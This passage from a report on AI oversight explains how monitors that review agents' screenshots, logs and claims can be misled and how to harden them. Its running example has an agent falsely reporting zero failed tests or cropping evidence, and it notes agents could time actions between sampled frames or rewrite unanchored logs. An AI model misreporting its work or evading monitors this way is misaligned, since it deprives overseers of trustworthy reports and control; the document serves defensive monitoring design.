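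The company therefore has to keep the image and remove the prose around it. The company may still want to know what the agent claims, because a precise claim gives the monitor something to check. To get one, it can have the agent fill in a form instead of writing a summary.

Existing systems do parts of this. OpenAI's *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, the March change to the Codex code, defines fields for each kind of action. For a shell command, these include the command, the folder, the permissions and an optional justification. Before the change, the justification could reach the monitor a second time as the stated reason for retrying an action. The change keeps it in its own field, which makes clear that the agent wrote it. But the field still accepts any sentence, including an argument that two failed tests don't matter.

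Anthropic lets software attach a short note to a tool result, for instance to tell the monitor that a query ran on a test database. Notes from ordinary settings count as unverified and can't establish what the user wanted. Anthropic also warns developers not to copy untrusted text into the notes. The length limit alone wouldn't keep out a persuasive argument, because the notes for one tool call can total 2,000 characters, enough for about three of the 80–100-word explanations in JUPE.

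The effects report in Wu and colleagues' experiment is stricter, because a program assembles it from fixed kinds of records. On a larger set of tasks, its median size was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record of what the command did. The report also counts the events it leaves out, which indicates how complete it is. Removing the lines that showed how files had changed raised the share of tasks that ended in harm from 7.8% to 13.7%. A form can therefore be too brief, so the booking company shouldn't replace its screenshot with a number.

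For the update with two failed tests, the form could look like this, with the screenshot beside it:

| Field | Who fills it in | What the field accepts | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Company software | The user's original words | Update the booking service |
| Action | Company software | An item from a fixed list | Put new version live |
| Tests run | Agent | A whole number | 42 |
| Tests failed | Agent | A whole number | 0 |
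| Failures to excuse | Agent | Test numbers and a ticket number | None |

The monitor now has a specific claim to compare with the picture, and two red rows contradict the zero. The agent has no room to say its review was careful or argue that the red rows are unimportant. The software should reject anything that doesn't fit a field, and the form shouldn't have a box for notes, because the agent could put its whole summary there. The screenshot should also have a neutral file name, such as "image 1".

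The last field lets the agent report a legitimate exception. Suppose the two failures really do concern a payment page that the company no longer uses. The agent enters 2 under "Tests failed", then gives the numbers of both tests and of the ticket in which the payments team retired the page. Company software looks up the ticket, checks that a person wrote it and that it covers both tests, and passes the result to the monitor, which can then rely on a record that someone else controls instead of the agent's argument.

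If no such ticket exists, the monitor flags the update even though the agent may be right. The company should therefore expect more false alarms and should set the monitor's threshold using the form, not the old summaries.

The agent can still enter false claims in a form, and a false zero can mislead the monitor just as a false caption would. A wrong conclusion can carry more weight when it seems to come from a tool, so the company should label the agent's entries as claims and keep them separate from the fields its own software fills in. Showing the claims only after the monitor has read the image may also help.

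No published experiment seems to compare forms with prose for a monitor that inspects screenshots. The company can run one by adding a version with the form to its paired test. If the monitor misses more with a false form than with the screenshot alone, the company should shorten the form or remove the agent's fields.

### Show, withhold or show late

These choices apply to a monitor that checks whether the evidence supports an action, because the same item can be evidence for one verdict and a distraction for another. Most of the warning signs will show up in a paired test or a human review of past verdicts.

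| Input | What to do | Sign of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Show it in the user's own words | If withheld, the monitor blocks actions that users plainly asked for |
| Agent's commands | Show them without the agent's descriptions | If the descriptions remain, rewording one changes the verdict on the same command |
| Standing instructions | Show them if only trusted people can edit them | The monitor becomes more lenient after an unapproved edit |
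| Screenshot, log or footage under review | Show it at a readable size | If it is missing or too small, the monitor passes failures that a person would notice at once |
| Other tool output, such as web pages | Withhold it and have software supply the facts the monitor needs | If shown, an outsider's text turns flags into passes; if withheld without a substitute, the monitor blocks values whose origin it can't see |
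| Agent's claims in fixed fields | Show them as claims, preferably late | Changing "2 failed" to "0 failed" turns flags into passes although the screenshot is the same |
| Agent's summary and explanations | Withhold them from the first verdict; show them late if a flag needs an explanation | If shown early, the monitor misses violations it catches without text; if never shown, human reviewers keep clearing flags for reasons the agent had given |
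| Agent's hidden reasoning | Withhold it from this monitor and give it to a separate one | If nobody reads it, later reviews find harmful plans in the reasoning behind approved actions |

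## Reading order and separate checks of each claim

Even when a monitor has to see the agent's claims, it can read the screenshot first. The booking company can enforce this order in software by withholding the claims until the monitor has described the screenshot and given a provisional verdict. The monitor then checks the claims one at a time.

| Step | What happens | In the booking example |
|---|---|---|
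| Describe | A first call shows the monitor the user's request and the screenshot, and asks for every row, its status and anything unreadable | 42 rows, of which 40 are green and two are red and read "failed" |
| Commit | In the same call, the monitor gives a provisional verdict with its reasons, and software saves both | Flag, because two tests failed |
| Reveal | Software opens the agent's form and splits it into claims | Five claims |
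| Check | For each claim, a new call shows the monitor the screenshot and that claim alone | Three confirmed, one refuted, one unclear |
| Decide | A last call turns the written results into a final verdict, and software logs any change with the reason for it | Flag, unchanged |

The five checks might produce these results:

| Agent's claim | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| The page shows the new version | Confirmed | The version number at the top |
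| The test run has finished | Confirmed | The status line |
| 42 tests ran | Confirmed | The number of rows |
| 0 tests failed | Refuted | The two red rows |
| No tests were skipped | Unclear | The page doesn't list skipped tests |

Checking the claims doesn't change the result here, because the monitor had already found the failures. If it had overlooked the red rows at first and provisionally passed the update, it would have gone back to the screenshot to check the fourth claim, found that claim false, and flagged the update instead.

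Changes from flag to pass need a stricter rule, since those are the changes a misleading account would be meant to produce. The company should allow such a change only if evidence the agent doesn't control resolves the original reason for the flag. The payments team's ticket would count, but the agent's own claim wouldn't. The log should record both verdicts, the claim that prompted the change and the evidence for it. Reviewers can then look up every flag the monitor dropped after reading the agent's claims.

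### The same rule in forensic science

Forensic scientists call this order linear sequential unmasking. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains, an examiner first studies the trace from the crime scene, such as a fingerprint, and notes its features without seeing the suspect's print. The examiner then compares the two, and from that point may make only certain changes and must record each one. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that orders all the information in a case, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant. In the booking company's database example, the monitor would read the batch entries first, then the script's success message, and then the agent's claims.

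The order is meant to prevent circular reasoning. An examiner who has just studied a suspect's clear print may start seeing its features in a smudged trace. In 2004, the FBI matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to an innocent man, Brandon Mayfield, and several other experts confirmed the match. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory later put more emphasis on a linear approach, partly because an official investigation had found circular reasoning behind the error.

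Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used this case to test five experienced fingerprint examiners. For each examiner, they found a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. A colleague then presented that pair to the examiner as the FBI's mistaken match. The examiners had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background information. Three now called the prints a definite non-match, one found too little information to decide, and only one repeated the original verdict.

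Curley, Munro and colleagues, in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, object that five people are too few to generalise from and that the experiment had no control group, so some examiners might have changed their minds on a second look without any story. The story was also unusually strong, because it told them what the right answer was supposed to be. Another experiment gave examiners more ordinary context, either that the suspect had confessed or that the suspect had a verified alibi. They changed 17% of their earlier judgments, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. That figure is probably a better guide to the usual size of the effect than four out of five.

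Other studies besides these two experiments support the finding. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review by Cooper and Meterko that counted 29 studies showing confirmation bias, across 14 forensic disciplines. But Curley and colleagues note that Cooper and Meterko also criticised the small samples and found that none of the studies reported how participants were randomised.

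Curley and colleagues also argue that context can make a decision more accurate, even if it is formally irrelevant to the task. That argument has some force for agents, since most of their success reports are true. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* answers it with a model by Bill Thompson, in which irrelevant information lowers the examiner's threshold for declaring a match and markedly raises the risk of convicting an innocent person. According to Curley and colleagues, Thompson thinks the jury should weigh the context and the examiner should report only on the trace. The same division makes sense for a monitor whose verdict goes to a human reviewer. If the agent's summary has already influenced that verdict, a reviewer who reads both will count the summary twice.

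These experiments show that context can change how an expert reads a trace. They don't test whether a fixed reading order prevents this, but some of the experiments on models do.

### Telling the monitor to be careful

Keeping everything in one prompt and adding a sentence of advice would take much less work. Cai and colleagues tested five such sentences on ten of JUPE's judges, using the deliberately persuasive explanations.

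| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, no advice | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative about accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

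Only the first two kinds of advice helped noticeably on average. The gains were six and three percentage points; the 25% and 13% that Cai and colleagues report are relative increases. Neither kind of advice brought the judges back to the rejection rate they had without explanations.

Most of the gain came from a stricter threshold, since d′, calculated from the averages in the table, stays between 0.48 and 0.56 in every row. The pattern is clearest in Gemma 3-12B. Advice to be conservative raised its rejection of wrong answers from 25.8% to 48.5% and of right answers from 9.8% to 24.8%, while its d′ stayed at 0.64. InternVL3.5-8B became slightly less likely to reject wrong answers when given the same advice.

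Answering first did help Gemini 3 Flash. It rejected 37.4% of wrong answers instead of 30.8%, with almost no increase in rejected right answers. It was the best of the 14 judges at answering JUPE's questions, and a judge can benefit from its own answer only if that answer is usually right. However, the explanation was already in the prompt when the judges worked out their answers, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when a monitor commits to an answer before seeing the explanation.

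### Withholding the text from the first reading

Lai and Huang tested this on their images that defy common sense. In their method, System-2 Visual Arbitration, a first model call receives the image and the question and produces a report. A second call receives the question, the report and the outside text, but no image. Its prompt tells it to follow the report if the text contradicts the report and the first call's confidence is above 0.7. If that confidence is below 0.4, or the report states that the detail isn't visible, the second call may rely on the text.

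Lai and Huang also ran a version in which the first call could read the text, to separate the effect of using two stages from the effect of withholding the text. The table shows the accuracy with false text.

| Model | Image and text in one call | Two stages, first call sees the text | Two stages, text withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
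| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 41.7% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 77.8% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% |

For most models, the two stages and their rules for weighing the report helped more than withholding the text. Withholding it added 20.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 3.5 to 8.2 points for four others, but Kimi K2.5 lost five points. Qwen3-VL Instruct did best with everything in one call.

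GPT-5.1's accuracy with true text rose from 17.8% in one call to 79.4% with the full method. The scores with false text therefore can't be explained mainly by a second call that rejected all text, although this would have scored well because the false text was always wrong. The prompt's wording also mattered. GPT-5.1 scored only 24.5% with false text when it had to describe the image and then answer within a single call.

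The benefit also depended on who wrote the false text. On the 100 images whose false text GPT-4o had rewritten, the full method still raised GPT-5.1's score from 68% to 85%, but the other three models did better with one call. Qwen3-VL Instruct, for instance, scored 84% with one call and 68% with the full method. The booking company should therefore compare both designs on its own monitor, using text that its own agent wrote.

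### Checking the claims in a separate call

Reading order controls the monitor's first impression, but the monitor still has to find out which of the agent's claims are false. Models often repeat a reassuring claim without checking it. Liu and Gao tried eight ways to make code auditors check such claims. The table shows how much each changed deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions when the notes contained false assurances.

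| Strategy | Change in detection |
|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | +11 points |
| Remove all assurances | No effect |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | +18 points, then +8 on new functions |
| Print the cited line of code beside each note | No effect |
| Check claims in a separate call and withhold the refuted ones | +6 points |
| Check claims in a separate call and list the refuted ones | +13 points, then +12 on new functions |
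| Audit without notes first, then reconsider with them | +5 points |
| Audit first, then reconsider with checked notes | +6 points |

Rewording raised detection by eight points on 66 vulnerable functions that Liu and Gao hadn't used to choose it, a gain that could easily have been chance. They had picked it because it did best on an earlier set of functions, where it raised detection from 64% to 82%, a result that remained significant after a correction for testing several strategies. A company that tries several prompts on one test set and keeps the winner also risks overestimating how much that prompt helps, so it should keep some cases back for a final test.

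After this failure, Liu and Gao developed the remaining strategies on one set of functions and chose one. They fixed their hypotheses before running it once on another set. The chosen strategy used two calls. The first call received the code and all the claims, marked each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quoted the line that decided it. The second call did the audit using the confirmed claims, the unclear claims, labeled as unclear, and a separate list of the refuted claims.

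For deepseek-chat, this raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% (*p* = 0.002) and did not lower it when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, detection under false assurances rose from 78% to 84%, which was not significant, and fell by five points when the notes were true, which could also be chance.

Listing the refuted claims worked better than hiding them. A false claim about a missing check points to where the flaw is, so an auditor who knows that the code contradicts the claim has a reason to look there. The booking company's last call should likewise receive the sentence "0 tests failed: refuted, two rows read 'failed'" rather than a list that omits the claim.

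The last two rows of the table are less encouraging for the five-step procedure. Auditing first, the closest of these strategies to a provisional verdict, made true notes more useful but did little against false assurances. Combining it with checked claims improved results less than checking claims alone. These were small exploratory tests on code, and the auditor saw the earlier verdict when it reconsidered. No published experiment seems to have tested all five steps together on a monitor that inspects screenshots. The company should test the checks with and without a provisional verdict before deciding to use both.

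### Correcting the answer before judging it

In BIRCH, a method that Zou and colleagues propose for judges that prefer the more informative of two answers, the judge sees the image and both answers from the start. It first corrects whatever the image contradicts and removes unsupported details, with an explanation. It then merges the corrected answers into one reference text, called an anchor, and compares the original answers with it. In one example, an answer identifies an aircraft as a Boeing 747. In the anchor, this becomes "a commercial airliner", with a note that the image doesn't confirm the model.

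The obvious alternative is to have the judge write its own answer first and use that as the reference. Zou and colleagues compared the two with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Method | All pairs | More informative answer is better | Less informative answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Judge's own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% |

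Having its own answer made the judge too strict. In one case, it rejected a correct answer for including a sign's location, because its own answer had left out the sign. BIRCH avoids this because the anchor covers every detail in either answer.

BIRCH raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.8 points across eight judges and two benchmarks. Weaker models mostly gained less because they were worse at correcting the answers. When GPT-5 rated correctness, the original answers averaged 3.1 and 3.2, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's anchors received 4.4 and those of the older LLaVA-1.5-13B received 3.7.

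BIRCH leaves much of the problem in place. When the less informative answer was better, GPT-4o with BIRCH still chose it less than half the time, which is worse than chance. Zou and colleagues explain that a detailed answer can influence the judge while the judge is writing the anchor, and that a judge may prefer the wrong answer even when the anchor is accurate.

For the booking company, the anchor would be a corrected version of the agent's form. The monitor would change "42 tests run, 0 failed" to "42 tests run, 2 failed", and the difference would justify the flag. Zou and colleagues tested only choices between two answers, so their gains don't show how well a monitor would do with a single account.

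### Where the procedure fails

Unlike a fingerprint, a screenshot can contain a message to the examiner. If the page has a false success banner, the monitor reads it during the first step, when the procedure is supposed to protect it from misleading text. The company can cover words that came from outsiders, such as the customer's sentence in the error list. For words that belong to the page, it can ask the monitor to list the individual rows first and then check the banner against them. This will fail if the banner has already changed how the monitor reads the rows.

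The first description can also miss the detail that matters, because a monitor that doesn't know what the agent will claim has no particular reason to examine two small labels in a long table. This can cause trouble when the claims are checked later. In the comparison with BIRCH, Zou and colleagues found that references written without seeing the answers often left out details the answers mentioned. When the reference was a general caption of the image, judges sometimes accepted unsupported details because the caption contained nothing to check them against.

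*MJ1* (2026) has the same weak point. This judging method describes the images, splits each response into claims and checks each claim against that description, so it can't use a failure that the description leaves out to refute a claim. The booking company's checks should go back to the screenshot itself, preferably to an enlarged section of it. A neutral question such as "How many rows read 'failed'?" is also safer than "Is it true that no tests failed?", which suggests an answer to the monitor.

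Separate calls to the same model aren't independent. Suppose the first description misses 20 of 100 violations, and the later check alone would also miss 20. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, only about 4 violations get past both. If the model misreads the same screenshots each time, all 20 get past both. Li and colleagues tested an instruction to look at the image first, but it helped less with errors of this kind. In cases where a decision model had accepted a false description even when asked about it separately, the error rate stayed above 50%.

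Using a different vendor's model for the checks should reduce the overlap, although two models can still misread the same small print. The company should also keep the first verdict out of the checks. The experts who confirmed the FBI's match knew a colleague had already made it, so their agreement added less evidence than it seemed to.

### What five claims cost

The procedure takes *n* + 2 calls for *n* claims: one for the description and provisional verdict, one for each claim, and one for the final decision. Five claims therefore take seven calls instead of one.

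| Design | Calls | Extra calls | Times the monitor processes the screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one call | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Five claims checked together | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Five claims checked separately | 7 | 6 | 6 |

If the agent writes free text instead of filling in a form, splitting it into claims takes one more call. For a full-size screenshot, the separate checks raise the image input from 2,040 to 12,240 patches per case. The five checks can run at the same time, so the delay is closer to that of three calls than seven. For comparison, BIRCH's single extra pass raised the average time per case from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds on one open model.

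Liu and Gao's 12-point gain came from one call that checked all the claims together, so there is no evidence yet that separate checks justify four more calls. Separate checks do prevent the monitor from using one false claim to support another. A sensible compromise is to check claims together by default and use a separate call for any claim that would clear a flag or permit an irreversible action.

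More checks also mean more chances to reject something true. In Liu and Gao's tests, deepseek-chat wrongly refuted 2% of true assurances. At that rate, and with independent errors, the chance of at least one wrong refutation among five true claims is

$$1 - 0.98^5 = 0.096$$

If any refuted claim triggered a flag, the hypothetical monitor from the measurement section could raise about 950 more false alarms on its 9,900 harmless actions, nearly doubling the current 990. The company should decide in advance which claims can trigger a flag by themselves. A false claim about the number of failed tests should trigger one, while a wrong count of the tests run could be logged for later review.

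## Evidence the agent did not choose

A monitor can read the screenshot first, check every claim against it and still be wrong, because the agent may have cropped out the red rows. If the agent submits the cropped screenshot without a summary, there is no false text to withhold from the monitor, and even a monitor that reads every visible row correctly will find nothing to flag.

An honest agent can leave out the failures too, for instance because it stopped scrolling once the results looked good. Some developers even train agents to select their own evidence, since reviewing a few snapshots takes less work than reviewing a whole session. In *SmartSnap*, Cai, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained agents that operate phone apps this way, and the agents ended up submitting about 1.5 snapshots per task. The judge had to assume that anything missing from the snapshots had not happened. Under that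 rule, an agent gets no credit for a required step it can't show, but any violation it leaves out is also treated as if it hadn't happened.

### True pictures and false conclusions

In *VisualMontage*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how far true pictures can mislead a model. They paired 61 videos of rescues, industrial work, sports training and other events with 544 claims that the videos contradict. For each claim, they prepared a sequence of 5 to 12 items, made up of unaltered video frames and accurate captions. Twelve models judged whether each claim was true, five times per claim. The models also judged the claims without pictures, and with frames sampled from the whole video in their original order.

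On average, the six proprietary models accepted the false claim in 62% of cases with the selected frames, 8% with frames in source order and less than 1% with the claim alone. The six open models averaged 69%, 9% and 2%. The table shows seven of the twelve models.

| Model | Accepted, claim alone | Accepted, frames in source order | Accepted, selected frames | Accepted with at least 0.8 confidence, selected frames |
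|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 8% | 62% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4% | 66% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1% | 15% | 70% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 1% | 64% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1% | 7% | 49% | 18% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3% | 7% | 79% | 78% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 3% | 19% | 48% | 46% |

The gap between 8% and 62% reflects both the choice of frames and their order, because the comparison used other frames from the same videos. When Hu and colleagues showed the proprietary models randomly chosen frames in shuffled order, acceptance stayed at 8%. Shuffling therefore does little harm by itself when the frames come from the whole video.

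Inaccurate captions explain little of the effect. A separate model checked the finished sequences and passed 93% of them. Counting only those that passed lowers the average for proprietary models from 62% to 57%. However, Hu and colleagues started with 620 claims, and the results cover only those for which a finished sequence existed.

A company could require high confidence before its monitor accepts a claim. That would have helped a lot with Claude Haiku 5.5 and hardly at all with Qwen3-VL-32B. This requirement would also cause the monitor to reject some true claims, and the experiment doesn't show how many.

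### Captions and second reviewers

Removing the captions would have been the wrong defence here, because it made the model more likely to accept the false claim. On 38 sequences about aerospace operations, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted the claim 64% of the time with pictures and captions, 72% with the pictures alone and 42% with the captions alone. Replacing the captions with neutral descriptions lowered the rate only from 64% to 61%. Hu and colleagues suggest that accurate captions specify what each picture shows, which makes a false connection between pictures less likely. This is only weak evidence, since the test covered one model and one subject. False captions, by contrast, do harm by contradicting the picture.

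A second reviewer, given the same sequence and the first model's verdicts and reasons, helped only partly. After its review, the false acceptance rate ranged from 35% to 77% across the twelve models. For GPT-6 Sol, the rate fell from 62% to 40%, while a majority vote of the model's own five answers gave a rate of 63%.

In a smaller test, Qwen3-VL-8B served as both the first model and the reviewer on 72 emergency-response cases. When the reviewer saw only the sequence, it corrected 15% of the first model's mistakes but accepted 42% of the claims that the first model had rightly rejected. The overall rate did not change.

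Hu and colleagues also asked Claude Haiku 5.5 to detect misleading picture sequences about sports training. It flagged 21% of them and 10% of ordinary sequences, a d′ of about 0.5. When it inspected the pictures one at a time, it flagged ordinary sequences slightly more often than misleading ones. Each picture was genuine, so single pictures held almost no evidence that a sequence was misleading.

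### How a camera feed differs

Hu and colleagues simulated an assistant that reads social media. The pictures appeared under several publishers' names, with posting times instead of capture times, and the models couldn't look up the original video. Selective pictures are also a problem on real social media. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026) found in *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation* that images giving a slanted view of the truth are among the most common types of visual misinformation on X.

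A camera feed has one known source and a capture time for every frame, and the rest of the recording is available, so the 62% does not estimate how often a camera monitor would miss a violation. The conditions behind the 8% are closer to those of a monitor that receives frames from the whole recording, although the models were judging a stated claim, not searching for violations. If the agent under review picks a few frames and the monitor can't see the rest, the camera feed becomes much more like the social-media case.

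Giving the monitor the full record beside the agent's selection may not be enough. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 news previews, each with a headline and a picture, and also gave them the full articles. Half of the previews were factually correct but misleading because of what they left out.

| Model | Misleading previews flagged | Other previews flagged | d′ |
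|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 71% | 32% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% | 2.5 |

The small model missed more than half of the misleading previews even when it was given the facts they left out. The reasoning version flagged more previews but was no better at distinguishing misleading previews from those that weren't. The booking company would be safer if the monitor judged the full record without the agent's selection.

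### A recorder that the agent can't control

The company can run a separate recorder so that the agent no longer chooses which page is captured, when it is captured or how the image is cropped. The recorder is a small program that runs under an account the agent can't change. When the test run ends, it opens the results page, captures all 42 rows at a readable size and sends the images to the monitor. If the monitor needs a closer view, it can get one from the recorder.

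In long sessions, someone still has to choose which of the recorder's images the monitor reads. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) explains that putting every screenshot into one prompt makes the decisive one hard to find, while using only the last few may leave it out. Its verifier instead scores every screenshot for relevance to each requirement and examines the best matches for each. This suits the booking company as long as the verifier scores everything the recorder captured.

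### Sampling at random

Recordings from cameras and screens are usually too long for a monitor to read in full. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that many video models take 8, 16 or 32 evenly spaced frames, however long the video is. Sixteen frames from a two-minute video are about eight seconds apart, so a four-second event can fall between two of them. An agent that knows the sampling times could also act between them.

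Checking frames at random times removes that possibility if the agent can't learn the times in advance. If an event is visible for a share *q* of the recording, the chance that at least one of *n* independent frames shows it is $1 - (1-q)^n$, the same formula as for an attacker's repeated attempts. The table uses an event visible for 2% of the recording (*q* = 0.02) and a hypothetical monitor that recognises the event in 80% of the frames that show it and wrongly flags one harmless frame in a thousand.

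| Frames | At least one shows the event | Monitor recognises it at least once | False alarm on a harmless recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63.6% | 55.4% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 80.1% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 98.2% | 96.0% | 18.1% |

The figures in the last two columns are accurate only if mistakes on different frames are independent. A poor camera angle that makes the event unrecognisable will do so in every frame, so more frames won't help. Many frames are also a lot to process, since 200 full-size screenshots at 2,040 patches each come to 408,000 patches.

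The company can improve its chance of catching an event without using more frames by dividing the recording into equal parts and drawing one random moment from each. With 50 parts, the average chance that a frame shows a single unbroken event of this length rises from 64% to 83%. With 100 parts, the event always fills at least one whole part, so at least one frame must show it. The gain is smaller for events split into several short pieces, but this method never does worse than independent draws.

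An event that lasts five seconds in an eight-hour recording has only a 3.4% chance of appearing in 200 independently sampled frames. Deleting a database can take less than five seconds, so the company shouldn't rely on sampled frames to catch it.

### Querying the system directly

Much of the relevant evidence never appears on a screen. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that a judge that reads only the material it receives can't inspect files, database records or the present state of a program. In the database example, the company's software can count the bookings in both databases and will find 48,210 in the old one and 38,210 in the new one, whatever is written in the last line of the log. Equal totals would not prove that the copies are identical, so the software should also compare the records.

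*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared programmed checks with a model that judged from screenshots. On 120 desktop tasks, the checks matched human verdicts 113 times and the model did so 95 times. Some of the agent's mistakes were too small to notice in a screenshot, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of neighbouring cells. Other evidence had scrolled out of view in a terminal. The model also relied on the agent's reasoning to decide which screenshots to inspect, which may have contributed to some of the model's errors.

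The programmed checks needed testing too. The original versions agreed with people on 85% of these tasks, and the versions repaired by Wei and colleagues agreed on 94%. The comparison also favours programmed checks, because the researchers had excluded 17 tasks that required a visual judgment, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes. The booking company should query the system for counts, settings and file contents, and use pictures only for questions about appearance.

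For less predictable tasks, the monitor can decide what to query, as OpenAI's Auto-review can with its read-only checks. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a second model that inspects the live system for it. The table shows how often different judges agreed with programmed checks, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Judge | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Three methods that read only recorded screenshots (4B model) | 63–65% |
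| Can request inspections, 4B model without training | 70% |
| Can request inspections, GPT-5.4 without training | 68% |
| Can request inspections, 4B model trained to choose them | 74% |

A much larger model did no better without training, because the hard part was knowing what to check. In one task, every slide of a presentation needed notes. GPT-5.4 requested a slide-by-slide comparison that produced no verdict, while the trained judge looked for a single slide without notes. The booking company can likewise ask for a list of tests that did not pass, so that one result settles the question.

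Wang and colleagues also warn that inspecting a live system can change it. The company should give the monitor read-only access and save the evidence before inspection starts. Where possible, queries should return numbers or fixed values, because a free-text field might contain an instruction that a customer planted.

### What auto mode gained from facts about the repository

Anthropic's auto mode provides some evidence that such facts help a working monitor. Its miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more facts about the code repository. The safety company Apollo Research had inserted the attacks into records of real coding sessions during a two-week pilot. According to Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), it gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and a list of recommendations, and Anthropic implemented the recommendations.

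Anthropic reports that Apollo Research then repeated the test with a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The monitor caught about half of the attacks in this set that it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% covers both sets. If the monitor had also missed 12% of the unseen set at first, these changes would leave a miss rate of about 8% on that set, so the improvement doesn't seem limited to attacks that Anthropic had studied.

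The extra facts may not deserve all the credit. Anthropic describes several other recent changes:

- The monitor can no longer approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination.
- New rules distinguish secrets from other confidential data and state where each may go.
- The monitor checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted.

The first change could lower the miss rate without giving the monitor any new information. Anthropic did not publish a test of each change by itself or the false-alarm rate in the retest, so part of the improvement may come from a stricter threshold.

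### Logs that reveal later changes

When the monitor can't query the past state of a system, it has to rely on a log. A hash-chained log makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different one. Each entry's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint before it:

$$h_i = \mathrm{hash}(h_{i-1},\ \text{entry}_i)$$

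The example below uses the last three lines of the database log, with invented and shortened fingerprints. In the last column, somebody has changed the first line to "Batch 4 written: 10,000 bookings" and recalculated the chain.

| Original entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 4 timed out and skipped | 7c1e | b093 |
| Batch 5 written: 8,210 bookings | 52af | 1d68 |
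| Check succeeded: all bookings copied | e904 | 36fb |

The second and third lines still have the same words, but their fingerprints have changed. If the company saved the final fingerprint, e904, somewhere the agent can't write, it will notice that the chain now ends in 36fb. Without that outside copy, an agent with access to the log could rebuild the whole chain without being detected. The company should save the latest fingerprint often, because the chain doesn't protect entries written since the last save.

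The chain proves that these entries, in this order, produced the saved fingerprint. But a tamper-evident log preserves false entries, such as the success message in the third line, along with true ones, and it can't reveal an event that no program logged.

### Signed images

The open standard C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, offers similar protection for pictures and video. A camera or program attaches a manifest, which is a signed record of the file's origin, edits and any use of AI. Creating the signature requires a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Leica released the first consumer camera that attaches these manifests in October 2023.

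*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a valid signature shows that the key holder signed the manifest and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the manifest's statements are true. An attacker can also remove a manifest and attach a new one signed with another key. The company therefore has to check that the key belongs to its own recorder or camera, and keep that key away from the agent. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) makes the more general point that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer.

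A missing manifest proves very little about an ordinary picture, because screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove it. But if the company's own recorder signs every image, a missing signature is a good reason to flag the action. The company should check the original file before any software shrinks it for the monitor.

Timing is a further weakness. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises the C2PA specifications for not guaranteeing that the camera and the person checking the file agree on when it was made. A genuine image of last week's successful test run might then pass as one of today's run. To prevent this, the monitor can send a new random number with each request, and the recorder can include it in the record it signs.

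The methods answer different questions about the evidence:

| Question | Hash-chained log | Signed image | Direct query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anyone changed it since? | Yes or no, up to the last fingerprint saved outside | Yes or no, for the parts the signature covers | Doesn't show earlier changes |
| Who produced it? | Not without a signature | Whoever holds the key | The company's own software |
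| Is it recent? | Shows the order of entries, not the time | Only with a trusted clock or a new random number | Yes, at the moment of the query |
| Did it leave anything out? | Can't show events that nobody logged | Can't show what was outside the frame | Can't show what the query didn't cover |
| Did someone stage it? | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell if someone prepared the state beforehand |

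*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) likewise notes that a signature can't establish that a scene is true. If somebody moves a broken machine out of view before an inspection, the camera's signed picture of the tidy room will be authentic but misleading.

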